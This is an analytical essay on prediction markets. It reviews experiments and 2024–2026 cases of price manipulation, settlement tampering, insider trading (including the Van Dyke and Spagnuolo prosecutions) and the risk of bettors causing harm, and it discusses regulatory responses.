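*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, a 2008 experiment, studied people who watch a market without trading, as newspaper readers do. Manipulators earned a bonus when more observers predicted the outcome the manipulators wanted them to predict. The manipulators tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

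The manipulators in both experiments had to pay for their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint. Eight traders each received a private signal about which of two outcomes was true, and each signal had a two-thirds chance of being right. If six of the eight signals pointed to the same outcome, its probability was 94%. The manipulators knew the true outcome, had plenty of money to trade with, and did not care about trading profits. They earned more when people watching the market made worse forecasts.

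These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine the signals and misled the forecasters. But they mainly affected completed trades, so a careful observer could still have learned something from traders' outstanding offers to buy and sell.

Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators and ran only one session of each version. Real manipulators seldom know the true outcome. But the experiment, unlike earlier ones, included the kind of opponent Yglesias was worried about, one who treats trading losses as an ordinary cost of lobbying.

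Fear of manipulation can also make a market less useful when nobody is manipulating it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base their decisions on market prices. Managers who suspected manipulation relied on prices too little and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated the prices. This is a problem for Alexander's hope that everyone will accept the market's answer, because a sceptic can dismiss that answer without finding an actual manipulator.

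### Small pushes in 817 markets

Studies of historical betting markets mostly support Hanson. Candidates have often bet on themselves to look stronger, and in the episodes economists studied, prices moved at first but soon returned to about where they had been. It is hard to be sure the manipulation failed, though, because nobody knows what prices would have done without it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment on Manifold, the site Alexander had used. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 points, lower it by 5 points, or leave it alone. Immediately afterwards, prices in the raised markets were about 10 points above those in the lowered ones. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had therefore undone a quarter of the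 manipulation in the first week but less than half in two months.

Alexander's push disappeared within an hour because everyone could see that Chen did not have a 95% chance of a felony charge. But if a price rises from 50% to 55%, a trader may reasonably suppose that somebody has learned something. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the more weight traders put on the market price when forming their own opinions, the less of the manipulation they reversed. If they put all their weight on the price, they reversed none of it.

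The experiment also somewhat supports the view that traders correct prices when they have the means. In markets with more traders than the median, they reversed 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% in the others. When Metaculus had the same question, giving traders an independent forecast to check against, they reversed 47%, compared with 23% when it didn't. Neither difference is statistically strong.

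These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost them more than about $2 to move. Nobody could gain much by correcting such a price, and Alexander never claimed that people would bother. A follow-up in 110 markets, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results, but the average bet was still under $16. The experiment is strong evidence that correction isn't automatic, but much weaker evidence about markets with millions of dollars in them.

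### The French trader

Polymarket had a much larger test in 2024. That autumn, markets put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models, and *The Wall Street Journal* found that four Polymarket accounts had been steadily buying contracts on a Trump win. In the *Journal*'s *The Trump Betting Whale Speaks Out* (2024), the man behind the accounts, who called himself Théo, said that he was a Frenchman who had traded for banks and that he had bet more than $30 million of his own money.

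Théo denied trying to create momentum for Trump. He thought the polls were underestimating Trump, as they had in 2016 and 2020, and put Trump's chances at 80% to 90%. He had commissioned a poll that asked people how their neighbours would vote. The newspaper could not rule out links to a political organisation. Polymarket said its own investigation had found no sign of manipulation, Swissinfo reported. According to Crane and Strumpf, the economist Rajiv Sethi had told the *Journal* that manipulation was the likely explanation, but he withdrew this two weeks later, after learning who the trader was and why he was betting. Trump won, and The Block reported an estimate that Théo had made almost $79 million from nine accounts.

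If Théo's account is true, he risked most of his available money because he had a strong opinion, not to manipulate the market. Alexander thinks people should do this when they know better than the market. Théo's bets still give some idea of what a manipulator with the same money could do.

Théo told the *Journal* that he opened more accounts because other traders backed away from quoting prices when he bought through his first one. They were sensibly guarding against a buyer who might know something, and a manipulator who hid his motives could expect the same treatment.

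He also held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote. He had these large shares even though $30 million is less than 1% of Polymarket's trading volume on the election, which was close to $3.7 billion according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). Trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so it greatly overstates the money needed to dominate a market.

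It is harder to say whether Théo made the price less accurate. Other large markets gave Trump similar odds, which suggests that Théo alone was not keeping the price high, though arbitrage could have spread his influence to them. Trump's victory doesn't settle the question because it is only one result.

### How much money a manipulator needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of an election market. The market had 100 bettors with fairly reliable information about the election and one rich bettor, or "whale", who always valued the contract 10 points too high. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause what the researchers considered a meaningful error.

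The mathematics behind this result is simple. A trader's order grows with their money and with the gap between their own estimate and the price. The price settles where orders to buy and sell balance, which makes it an average of everyone's estimates weighted by their money. If the other traders are right on average:

Error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's estimate

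A whale with 40% of the money and a 10-point error therefore moves the price by 4 points. The formula has no threshold at 40%. A manipulator can pretend to believe anything, so a whale with only 20% of the money can move the price by 10 points by trading as though the chance were 50 points higher than it is.

A quarter of the Trump contracts, at about 60 cents each, would be roughly 15% of the money in that market. If Trump's true chance was 50% and Théo believed it was 85%, the formula gives a distortion of about 5 points, which is at the lower end of the gap between markets and models. This calculation ignores money that other traders were holding back and assumes that the models were right.

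Smart and colleagues found that stubborn bettors made errors last longer, and that very strong herding towards the market price made the price swing back and forth. Well-informed bettors made money from the whale, as Hanson would expect. But Hanson was optimistic mainly because a manipulator's losses would attract new bettors, which can't happen in the simulation because its group of bettors is fixed. The simulation also gives everyone a steady supply of unbiased information, which real traders may not have.

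### The price of a headline

False odds reported in a newspaper can mislead readers even if the market corrects them a week later. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much money it would take to move a price and get it into the news. They matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles, and found 44,976 occasions when heavy one-sided trading accompanied a price change of at least 5 points.

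Where the relationship between trading and prices could be measured, a 5-point price change typically went with about $22,000 of net buying or selling. The press quoted the odds within a week of only about 1.4% of such changes. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a 5-point change went with about $5,200 of trading and had a 0.55% chance of a press mention. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the amount traded by the chance of a mention gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per mention at every level of prominence.

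Ibrahim and Zaki stress that they did not identify any manipulation. A real event can cause both the trading and the news story. Their figures also measure how much money accompanied past price changes, and someone deliberately pushing a price might meet more resistance from other traders. But a manipulator can sell the contracts afterwards, and so may lose much less than the amount traded. A campaign could also make news coverage more likely by sending reporters the new odds.

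Most pranksters can't afford to spend a million dollars, but an industry group, a government or a presidential campaign easily can. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters who quote odds also give the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume, and whether unusually one-sided trading had just moved the price. This would at least help readers recognise a price that other traders had not yet had time to correct.

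### Moving Bitcoin for ten seconds

Traders can still manipulate a market if they can change what the contract pays. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute period at or above its starting price. It settled on a single reading of a price that combined several exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push that reading across the starting price. Even if other traders reversed the move almost at once, the contract would already have settled.

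Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) first reported in June, in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, that this was happening on a large scale. They compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the bet was still nearly even and a small price change could decide it. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

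They then classified the tenth of the periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated, without using the contract's price or outcome. In normal periods, a side that traders gave at least a 90% chance just before the end lost 1% of the time. When late trading ran against such a side in a period classified as manipulated, the side lost 34% of the time.

Dealers who had sold the contracts might have been trading Bitcoin for an innocent reason, to limit their own risk. Dai and colleagues reply that a dealer has almost no risk left once a bet is nearly decided, yet the late price moves reversed the outcomes of such bets too. Dealers would also have traded gradually rather than in one burst at the end.

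Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary customers lost $7.6 million in the same periods. Dai and colleagues chose the 821 accounts by their profits and did not observe their Bitcoin trades, so some of the account holders may just have been lucky. The surge in Bitcoin trading is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which accounts profited.

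Bloomberg reported the findings in July, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would change the rule. Since 14 August it has settled the contract on an average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds counts for only a sixth as much. The late surge largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified in the same way made $7.4 million in 79 days under the old rule and $8,000 in the next 79 days. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because accounts picked for their past profits tend to do worse later, but the change in Bitcoin trading is hard to explain without the new rule.

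Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement method, but late trading rose only 7%, with no detectable effect on prices. Exchanges can therefore prevent this kind of manipulation fairly easily by running contracts for longer or averaging the final price. American law already requires contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but outside researchers were the ones who exposed the problem publicly.

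### The war map and the missile report

Averaging does not protect a contract that depends on one map or one news report. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, publishes maps of the fighting in Ukraine, and Polymarket used them to settle bets on which towns Russia would capture. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the map showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad just as a contract on the town was about to settle. The institute soon removed the edit and objected to the use of its maps for betting. The timing strongly suggests that the edit was meant to win a bet, but the institute did not say who had gained from it.

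In March 2026 the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported in *The Times of Israel* that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. People who stood to lose money pressed Fabian to write that only debris from an interception had fallen there, and some threatened his life. He refused to change the report.

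More money in a market makes a false price easier to correct, but it also increases the reward for tampering with the settlement. Traders who expect the tampering have no reason to trade against it. If they know that a false map will decide the bet, they profit by buying the side the map favours, and the price then accurately forecasts a false result. The vote on the Ukraine mineral deal worked in much the same way.

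Exchanges could wait a day or two before paying out and require several independent sources. A delay would probably have kept the edit to the map from affecting payouts, because the institute corrected it quickly. The delay would not have helped Fabian, since bettors would have had longer to threaten him. Requiring other sources would have protected him better, if other reporters had also been able to establish where the missile fell.

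## Insider trading and fairness to other bettors

A trader who already knows the outcome can profit without manipulating the market. A soldier who has seen the plan for a raid, for example, can buy the winning side. Insider trading is a serious offence in stock markets, but Hanson thinks prediction markets should welcome it. "You want them trading," he said of insiders in April 2026, as Roytburg reported in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026). He argues that the market exists to inform decisions, that accurate prices inform them better, and that insiders know the most.

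Alexander's FAQ treats insider trading as bad for other bettors but good for people who only read the price, because they get the insider's knowledge for free while the bettors on the other side lose money. It also concedes that bettors who fear insiders may stay away, which can make the price less accurate.

### Who pays the insider

Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and 20 out of 100 traders know whether it will. A dealer trades with anyone who asks but can't tell who these insiders are. The other 80 traders are guessing, so 40 buy a contract and 40 sell one, whatever the outcome.

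If the event is going to happen, all the insiders buy, so there are 60 buyers and 40 sellers. If it isn't, they all sell, so there are 40 buyers and 60 sellers. A request to buy therefore means a 60% chance that the event will happen, and a request to sell means a 40% chance. To break even, the dealer must sell at 60 cents and buy at 40.

An uninformed buyer pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average, losing an average of 10 cents. An uninformed seller loses the same amount. Each insider gains 40 cents, either by buying a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 or by selling one for 40 cents that pays nothing. In total, the 20 insiders gain the $8 that the 80 uninformed traders lose.

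Everyone else learns from the same trades. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each sale divides them by 1.5. If the event is going to happen, 25 trades will on average include 15 purchases and 10 sales. The five extra purchases raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1, and the price from 50 cents to about 88 cents.

This works only as long as the uninformed traders stay. Suppose they start to leave and the 20 insiders don't:

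| Uninformed traders left | Insiders' share | Dealer sells at | Dealer buys at | Uninformed trader's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 60 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| 40 | 33% | 67 cents | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| 20 | 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 5 | 80% | 90 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |

When bettors without inside information leave, trading becomes more expensive for those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave too. If only insiders were left, the dealer would have to sell contracts at $1 and offer nothing to buy them. Trading would stop, and the price would never reflect what the insiders know.

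Careful analysts may leave too. Someone who has studied the public evidence and correctly puts the chance at 55% would buy at 50 cents but not at 60. At the higher price, the market loses that research even if no insider trades.

The effect of insider trading on accuracy depends on the question. A few employees know a company's unpublished search rankings and outsiders can only guess, so a market on the rankings is probably more accurate if the employees can trade. Nobody knows in advance who will win a national election. A campaign worker may have seen a private poll, but the price mostly depends on people who analyse public information. If the risk of betting against insiders drives those people away, the market could lose more accuracy than the campaign worker adds.

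### The cases so far

The best-known defendant is Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the January raid on Venezuela that captured President Maduro. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, prosecutors accuse him of betting about $33,000 in the week before the raid that Maduro would soon be out of office and that American forces would enter Venezuela. He allegedly won about $400,000.

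Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. His lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades. They suggest he could have relied on public information, and may also argue that the military's policy on such bets was unclear. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that he faces five charges and that the judge has barred the defence from arguing that he is innocent because he did not break his non-disclosure agreements.

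The jury must also consider whether the bets were "swaps", a type of contract that federal commodities law covers. The judge left that question for the trial (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026), and the answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr. The legal definition includes contracts that pay out on an event with potential economic consequences. Prosecutors say contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026), while the defence says they were just bets.

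A separate investigation concerns bets on American action against Iran and Venezuela. In late August, federal authorities were preparing to charge a serviceman they believed had made more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Israel brought charges before the United States did. On 12 February 2026, prosecutors in Tel Aviv indicted a military reservist and a civilian for using classified operational plans to bet on Polymarket. The two were charged with security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice, but not with any financial crime (Macey and Enriques, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, 2026).

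More Israeli cases followed. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the arrest of an air force officer and notes that another officer, in a similar case in May, claimed the whole air force was gambling. The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL*, citing the Israeli outlet N12, reports that prosecutors expected to charge an air force major with breach of trust over bets on strikes in Iran and Yemen, pending a hearing.

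The largest corporate case is against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. American authorities accuse him of looking up the company's unpublished "Year in Search" rankings and using them to trade 23 contracts on Polymarket with almost perfect accuracy. He allegedly made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors and the CFTC filed cases against him in May 2026. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

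Gabriel Perez operated the White House teleprompter and used Kalshi to bet on what President Trump would say in his speeches. Kalshi noticed the suspicious trading, investigated and referred him to regulators, as CBS News reported in *White House teleprompter operator allegedly made nearly $100,000 on Kalshi bets*. He settled with the CFTC in August. CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets* reports that he must give up more than $100,000 in profits, pay a $65,000 fine and stay out of trading for three years.

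In September, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). Kalshi has fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who bet on their own races. Roytburg describes an anonymous Polymarket trader who made about $300,000 by correctly predicting four of President Biden's last pardons. The trader may have had inside information, but the correct bets don't prove it.

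### Whether readers learned anything

The Maduro bets apparently gave the public no information, though if Hanson is right, such trades should at least do that. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a study by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that Macey and Enriques cite, found that suspicious trades in the contract on Maduro leaving office by the end of January made about $485,000 on $38,500. The average purchase price was 7.4 cents, and the trades had no noticeable effect on the price.

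An insider makes the most money when the price barely moves as they buy, but people who read the price for information then learn the least. Insiders therefore have an incentive to hide their knowledge, for instance by buying slowly or through several accounts. Competition between insiders would push the price up faster, but very few people know about a secret raid.

Suppose instead that the price had jumped to 70 cents. Maduro's guards could have seen it as easily as anyone, and American soldiers might have died. So insider trading on a secret military operation is either useless to the public or dangerous to the people carrying it out. Hanson accepts that organisations may need to keep some secrets, and he doesn't defend every bet a soldier makes.

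The market on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize revealed the winner early. In the hours before the announcement, the price of the winner's contract rose from below 2% to well above 70%, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute looked into whether someone had leaked the result. Macey and Enriques say the market was working as it should. But learning the winner's name a few hours early probably didn't help anyone make a better decision.

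Hanson's argument is much stronger when an organisation is hiding something that outsiders need to know. Bets by engineers who know that a bridge will open two years late, or that a product is unsafe, would give the public months of warning. None of the cases above is like this. They mostly concern military strikes, search rankings, speeches and pardons, nearly all of which the organisations involved were going to reveal soon anyway.

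### How common insider trading is

Roberto Gomez-Cram and his co-authors, who attribute Polymarket's accuracy to a small skilled minority, also looked for likely insiders. They searched for accounts that had implausibly good records in markets where inside information exists, traded at suspicious times, and were willing to buy at almost any price. According to Macey and Enriques, Gomez-Cram's team flagged 967 of about 1.72 million accounts. These accounts made up 0.2% of trading volume, earned 1.3% of the profits, and appeared in only 6% of markets.

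If insiders were 0.2% of the traders in the worked example, the dealer could sell at 50.1 cents and an uninformed buyer would lose a tenth of a cent. But the flagged accounts are concentrated in certain markets. If those markets were of average size, insiders would account for about 3% of the trading in them, and the loss would be closer to 2 cents. The loss could be far larger in a contract on the wording of a single speech.

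The count also depends on how the researchers define a suspect. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a figure of 1,950 accounts from the same research team, about twice as many. Mitts and Ofir warn that tests based on track records may miss an insider who knows one thing and bets on it once. Many of the people in the court cases fit that description better than that of a habitual cheat.

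Mitts and Ofir searched much more broadly, scoring trades on features such as size, timing and profit. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, with total profits of $143 million. Because the test partly selected for profit, the flagged trades were bound to look profitable, so the total is not an estimate of insiders' profits. Across the resolved pairs, the traders' side won 75.03% of the time, while the prices they paid implied 74.35%. Nearly all the evidence of unusual knowledge comes from the most suspicious groups, which made $171.8 million more than their prices implied. The less suspicious groups made $52.8 million less than theirs implied.

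Even in the most suspicious groups, good forecasting can look the same as trading on a leak. A blockchain shows when an account traded and how much it won, but not who owns it, how they got their information, or whether they had promised to keep it secret.

Nechepurenko tried to measure leaks from prices alone. His score is the share of a contract's total price movement that happened before the news became public:

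Leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and pays $1 has a score of 0.5, because half of the price rise came before the news. Of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders could plausibly have traded, the score could be calculated for only 88. Only 12 of those scores were stable, because small changes in the assumed time of the news often changed the score a great deal.

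He also had a list of 32 markets from known or suspected insider episodes, but could score only one. Many used terms too vague to date the event, such as a "strike" or a leader being "out". A high score wouldn't prove a leak either, since good analysts can also move a price before the news.

These studies suggest that insider trading is rare on Polymarket as a whole, but they can't show how rare it is in markets on military action or company secrets. They also weaken Hanson's case somewhat, because if insiders do little of the trading and skilled outsiders account for most of the accuracy, banning insiders would make most markets only slightly less accurate.

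### What exactly is unfair

People who call insider trading unfair may mean that one side knew more than the other, that the insider broke a promise, or that the exchange invited novices into a bet they were likely to lose. These complaints call for different rules.

Unequal knowledge can't be wrong in itself. Macey and Enriques point out that almost every trade involves some difference in information, and that banning such differences would punish people for doing research. The US Supreme Court rejected an equal-knowledge rule for shares in 1980. It held that a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents at his firm had no duty to the people who sold him their shares. Théo, the French trader who commissioned his own poll before betting on Trump, also knew something that other bettors didn't, and few people would call that cheating.

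A critic could limit the objection to advantages that no amount of work can overcome. Anyone with enough money could have paid for a poll, but nobody outside the White House could have learned the teleprompter text through research. This is a better version of the complaint, although it covers some people who have done nothing dishonest, such as a candidate who has privately decided to withdraw.

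Breach of duty explains more of the court cases. Van Dyke and Spagnuolo are accused of using information that their employers had trusted them to keep secret. But under this theory the wronged party is the Army or Google, not the bettor on the other side. If Google had allowed its engineer to bet, he would have broken no promise, but other traders would have lost just as much.

The complaint about novices came up in the comments on one of Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias. A reader argued that these markets attract insiders, who expect to win, and gamblers, who expect to lose but enjoy the thrill. A defender of the markets asked what was morally questionable about betting on inside knowledge. The reader answered that typical bettors don't realize they are betting against people with privileged information, that the market "doesn't exactly warn them", and that it is wrong to lure people in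 to be fleeced.

The defender asked whether any two people in a transaction have identical information. The reader agreed that they don't, but said that norms differ between transactions. Someone who sells a house and hides a major flaw breaks the law, even though buyers know that sellers usually know more. Kalshi had just announced action against a producer for the YouTuber MrBeast and against a Californian politician. The reader thought such announcements gave unsophisticated bettors a false assurance that the markets were fair.

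The reader has the stronger argument. Pointing out that information is always unequal is a good reply to someone who demands equality, but the reader was asking for honesty about the inequality. The complaint is also more about the exchange than the insider, and it would apply even if every insider had permission to trade.

Hanson gives losing bettors the same advice he gives his finance students, which is that if you sit down at a poker table and can't see the fool, you should leave, because you are the fool. He compares people who stay to artists who starve for their dreams, or to a friend who went into debt buying too many jet skis. He is right that adults are entitled to take bad risks. But struggling artists have usually heard that most artists are poor, while telling bettors that an exchange bans insiders gives them a reason to keep betting.

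Platforms could cheaply answer most of this objection by warning customers that some traders may already know the answer and that most customers lose. But a warning people took seriously would drive away some of the bettors whose losses reward the informed traders. On Polymarket, novices lose far more to skilled outsiders than to suspected insiders, so concern for novices can't be limited to insider trading.

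### Journalists and secrets

Hanson also defends insiders by comparing them with people who talk to the press. Society lets organisations protect their secrets with contracts but also lets reporters try to uncover those secrets, and he wants a similar compromise for markets. His proposed test for any law that would stop government employees from trading on prediction markets is that, by the same logic, it should also stop them from talking to reporters.

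The commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that most leakers don't make money directly at another person's expense. Someone replied that leakers often hurt others to advance their careers or favoured policies. That is true, but a reporter can also check a leaked story, ask the government what harm it would do, and leave out the date of an attack, whereas nobody reviews a bet this way. The comparison with leaking also doesn't defend people who bet on classified information, because governments already punish those who give it to the press.

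Hanson's comparison with Wall Street is stronger. He calls insider trading "rampant" in ordinary markets, and Macey and Enriques cite estimates that it occurs before one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements. Prediction markets clearly did not create the problem. But the prevalence of insider trading shows only that the stock market's rules are poorly enforced, not that they are wrong.

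### Wolfers's "teleprompter guy"

The economist Justin Wolfers, who co-wrote the 2004 survey of prediction markets and signed the 2008 statement in *Science*, has become much more critical of these markets. In July 2026 he published *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* in his newsletter Platypus Economics. He used Perez to illustrate why you should ask why someone wants to do business with you before you do business with them.

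Wolfers argues that any market could have a "teleprompter guy" on the other side of the trade, and that once people understand this, markets can stop working. This is the process in the table above. He thinks sensible regulation can fix this problem by making people's information more equal, but he doesn't claim to know the right policy for the United States.

He still says that the markets' odds are more accurate than polls and pundits. His wider complaint is that a tool for gathering information has become a backdoor sportsbook.

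Wolfers also discusses a plan by Trump Media to sell early access to the president's posts on Truth Social. Somebody who paid for the posts and traded on them would break no promise and steal nothing, so a rule based on breach of duty would allow the trade. But the people on the other side would be no better off than those who traded against Perez. If that seems unfair, the law's focus on broken promises leaves out part of what people dislike about insider trading.

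His prediction that fear will shut markets down hasn't come true so far. Trading grew enormously in 2026 while the scandals were in the news. But most of it was on sport, where bettors have little reason to worry about soldiers using secret plans. Fear could still reduce trading on war or government policy, which matter far more to the public.

### Different rules for different markets

Macey and Enriques, two professors of business law, agree with Hanson that prediction markets shouldn't copy the stock market's approach to insider trading. Their argument starts with the purpose of each market. American shares are worth about $60 trillion, and their prices help decide which companies can raise money and how people's pensions grow. The outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's American exchange were together worth less than $500 million. These contracts don't finance anything, and their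 only value to society is the forecast they produce.

The two professors then describe the harms of insider trading in the stock market. An insider who trades on a planned takeover can push up the share price and make the takeover more expensive, so companies have less reason to look for good targets. Managers who can profit from bad news may take bad risks or delay announcements. Neither harm arises in most prediction markets, although both could in contracts on whether two companies will merge. The professors accept that the scrutiny used in the stock market may be appropriate for those few contracts.

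Dealers also widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to protect themselves from insiders, as in the worked example. This makes it more expensive for companies to raise money in the stock market, but Macey and Enriques say a casual bettor who leaves a prediction market loses only some entertainment. They want customers to be told what sort of market they are entering, and would let exchanges decide how much more to do, since exchanges earn fees and don't want to frighten people off.

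This underestimates the harm. Macey and Enriques themselves say that the crowd's losses pay for accurate prices, so forecasts also become less accurate if casual bettors leave. Exchanges will care about that only as far as it affects their fees, and they can earn large fees from sport even if their war markets are inaccurate.

They want insider trading rules to protect secrets, not other bettors. In their view, a soldier who trades on a secret plan should answer to military and criminal law, as he would if he had sold the plan to a foreign government, but a meteorologist with a better model should be free to trade. They would be stricter than current law about contracts on things that one person controls, such as a referee's decision or the words in an executive's speech. They would generally keep exchanges from listing these contracts, so that a teleprompter operator, for example, couldn't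 profit from seeing the speech early.

The proposal deals well with secrets and with people who control the outcome, but it does much less for novices, because they get only a warning, which the exchange has little incentive to make clear.

### The rules at the end of 2026

American law broadly follows the breach-of-duty approach. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, bans fraud in the markets the agency regulates, including trading on important secret information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. When the agency adopted the rule, it expressly declined to require that both sides of a trade have the same information. Hanson objects even to the breach-of-duty approach, because it turned a narrow rule about company officials into one for "everybody who had promised to keep a secret".

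A separate 2012 law restricts federal employees' trading on non-public information they get through their jobs. Both rules apply only if commodities law covers the contract, which is why the argument over swaps matters so much in the Van Dyke trial.

Prosecutors can also use the general fraud laws, but two recent appeals court rulings have narrowed them. One held that confidential information about a government agency's decisions isn't "property" under the wire fraud law. The other held that a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. Macey and Enriques think these rulings may limit some prediction-market cases.

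In February 2026 the CFTC warned that two traders disciplined by an exchange had "potentially" broken Rule 180.1. In June it proposed a rule that would make the risk of people misusing secret information one factor in deciding whether to prohibit a contract. Macey and Enriques want the agency to drop that factor in most cases, because the purpose of the market is to draw out information. Members of Congress have introduced at least eight bills on the subject, and the House Oversight Committee is investigating both large exchanges.

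The exchanges' rules are now broader than the law. In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket barred politicians from betting on their own races, athletes from betting on their own leagues, and employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. These bans apply whether or not the person has inside information, so they are easier to enforce than a rule that requires proving what someone knew.

An exchange still has to find out who its customers work for. Kalshi said in June that it would ask people in some sensitive markets about their jobs and set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). A dishonest insider can lie about a job or trade through a friend, but lying would make it harder to claim later that the bet was innocent.

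## Whether betting gives people reasons to cause harm

Changing an event to win a bet on it is called outcome manipulation. A doctor, for instance, could bet that a president will leave office early and then poison him. This may hurt people who never placed a bet, whereas an insider who only knows that an event is coming can take money from other bettors.

Many people also object to bets on death and war that have no effect on events, because they think it is wrong to profit from such things. Often only one of the two objections, profiting from suffering or encouraging harm, applies to a bet. For example, a bet on an earthquake may be in bad taste even though it can't cause one. A bet on a basketball player's rebounds can give him a reason to play badly, though it offends almost nobody.

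### The comparison with the stock market

Alexander's FAQ responds to the worry that people will cause harm to win bets by saying that this basically never happens in the stock market. He gives the example of Tesla, whose shares would plummet if Elon Musk died. Nobody seriously worries that Musk's doctor will bet against the company and poison him. Alexander thinks the law deters people, and that prediction markets are less tempting because they hold far less money. When he wrote, PredictIt's market on the presidential election had a volume of about $600,000, while a large company could be worth hundreds of billions.

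Hanson makes the same comparison in *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on Overcoming Bias, but he expects a substantial risk only where an event is far easier to influence than a company's share price. He advises anyone worried to first make sure that investigators can subpoena trading records.

Sabotage for profit is rare in the stock market, but it happens. In 2017 a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, after betting that its shares would fall. Investigators traced his trades, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The case supports Alexander's view that such crimes are hard to get away with, but also shows the threat of prison doesn't deter everyone.

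His point about the sums was very strong in 2022. Under PredictIt's $850 cap, even someone certain to win who bought contracts at 10 cents each could make only $7,650, a small reward for murdering a politician. The limits are now much higher. Polymarket users bet more than $529 million on whether and when the United States would strike Iran, according to *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (Futrelle, 2026). Trading volume overstates what anyone could win, but individual bettors made large profits. One user bet $87,000 on a strike when the price implied a 17% chance, and made almost $430,000, according to SAN's *Democrats eye prediction market laws after massive Iran war bet pays off*.

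The total amount of money in a market is also a poor guide to a trader's temptation to cause harm. If the same $87,000 had gone into a bet against a company's shares, and the death of its chief executive had cut the share price by 5%, the profit would have been $4,350. An event contract can rise from 17 cents to a dollar in a day, which hardly any share does. Stock options can narrow this gap in returns, but they don't let a trader bet directly on one person's death or one official's decision.

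Hanson's advice about trading records is easier to follow on Kalshi, which identifies its customers, than on Polymarket's international platform, which for years did not check identities and took payment in cryptocurrency.

### A basketball player and a chief executive

Bettors gain from changing an event in proportion to how many contracts they hold and how much they change its chances:

Average gain = number of contracts × increase in probability × $1

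If each contract pays $1 when an event happens, somebody with 100,000 contracts gains $1,000 on average for each percentage point they add to the event's probability. They will be tempted to act if this gain outweighs the effort, expense and risk of punishment.

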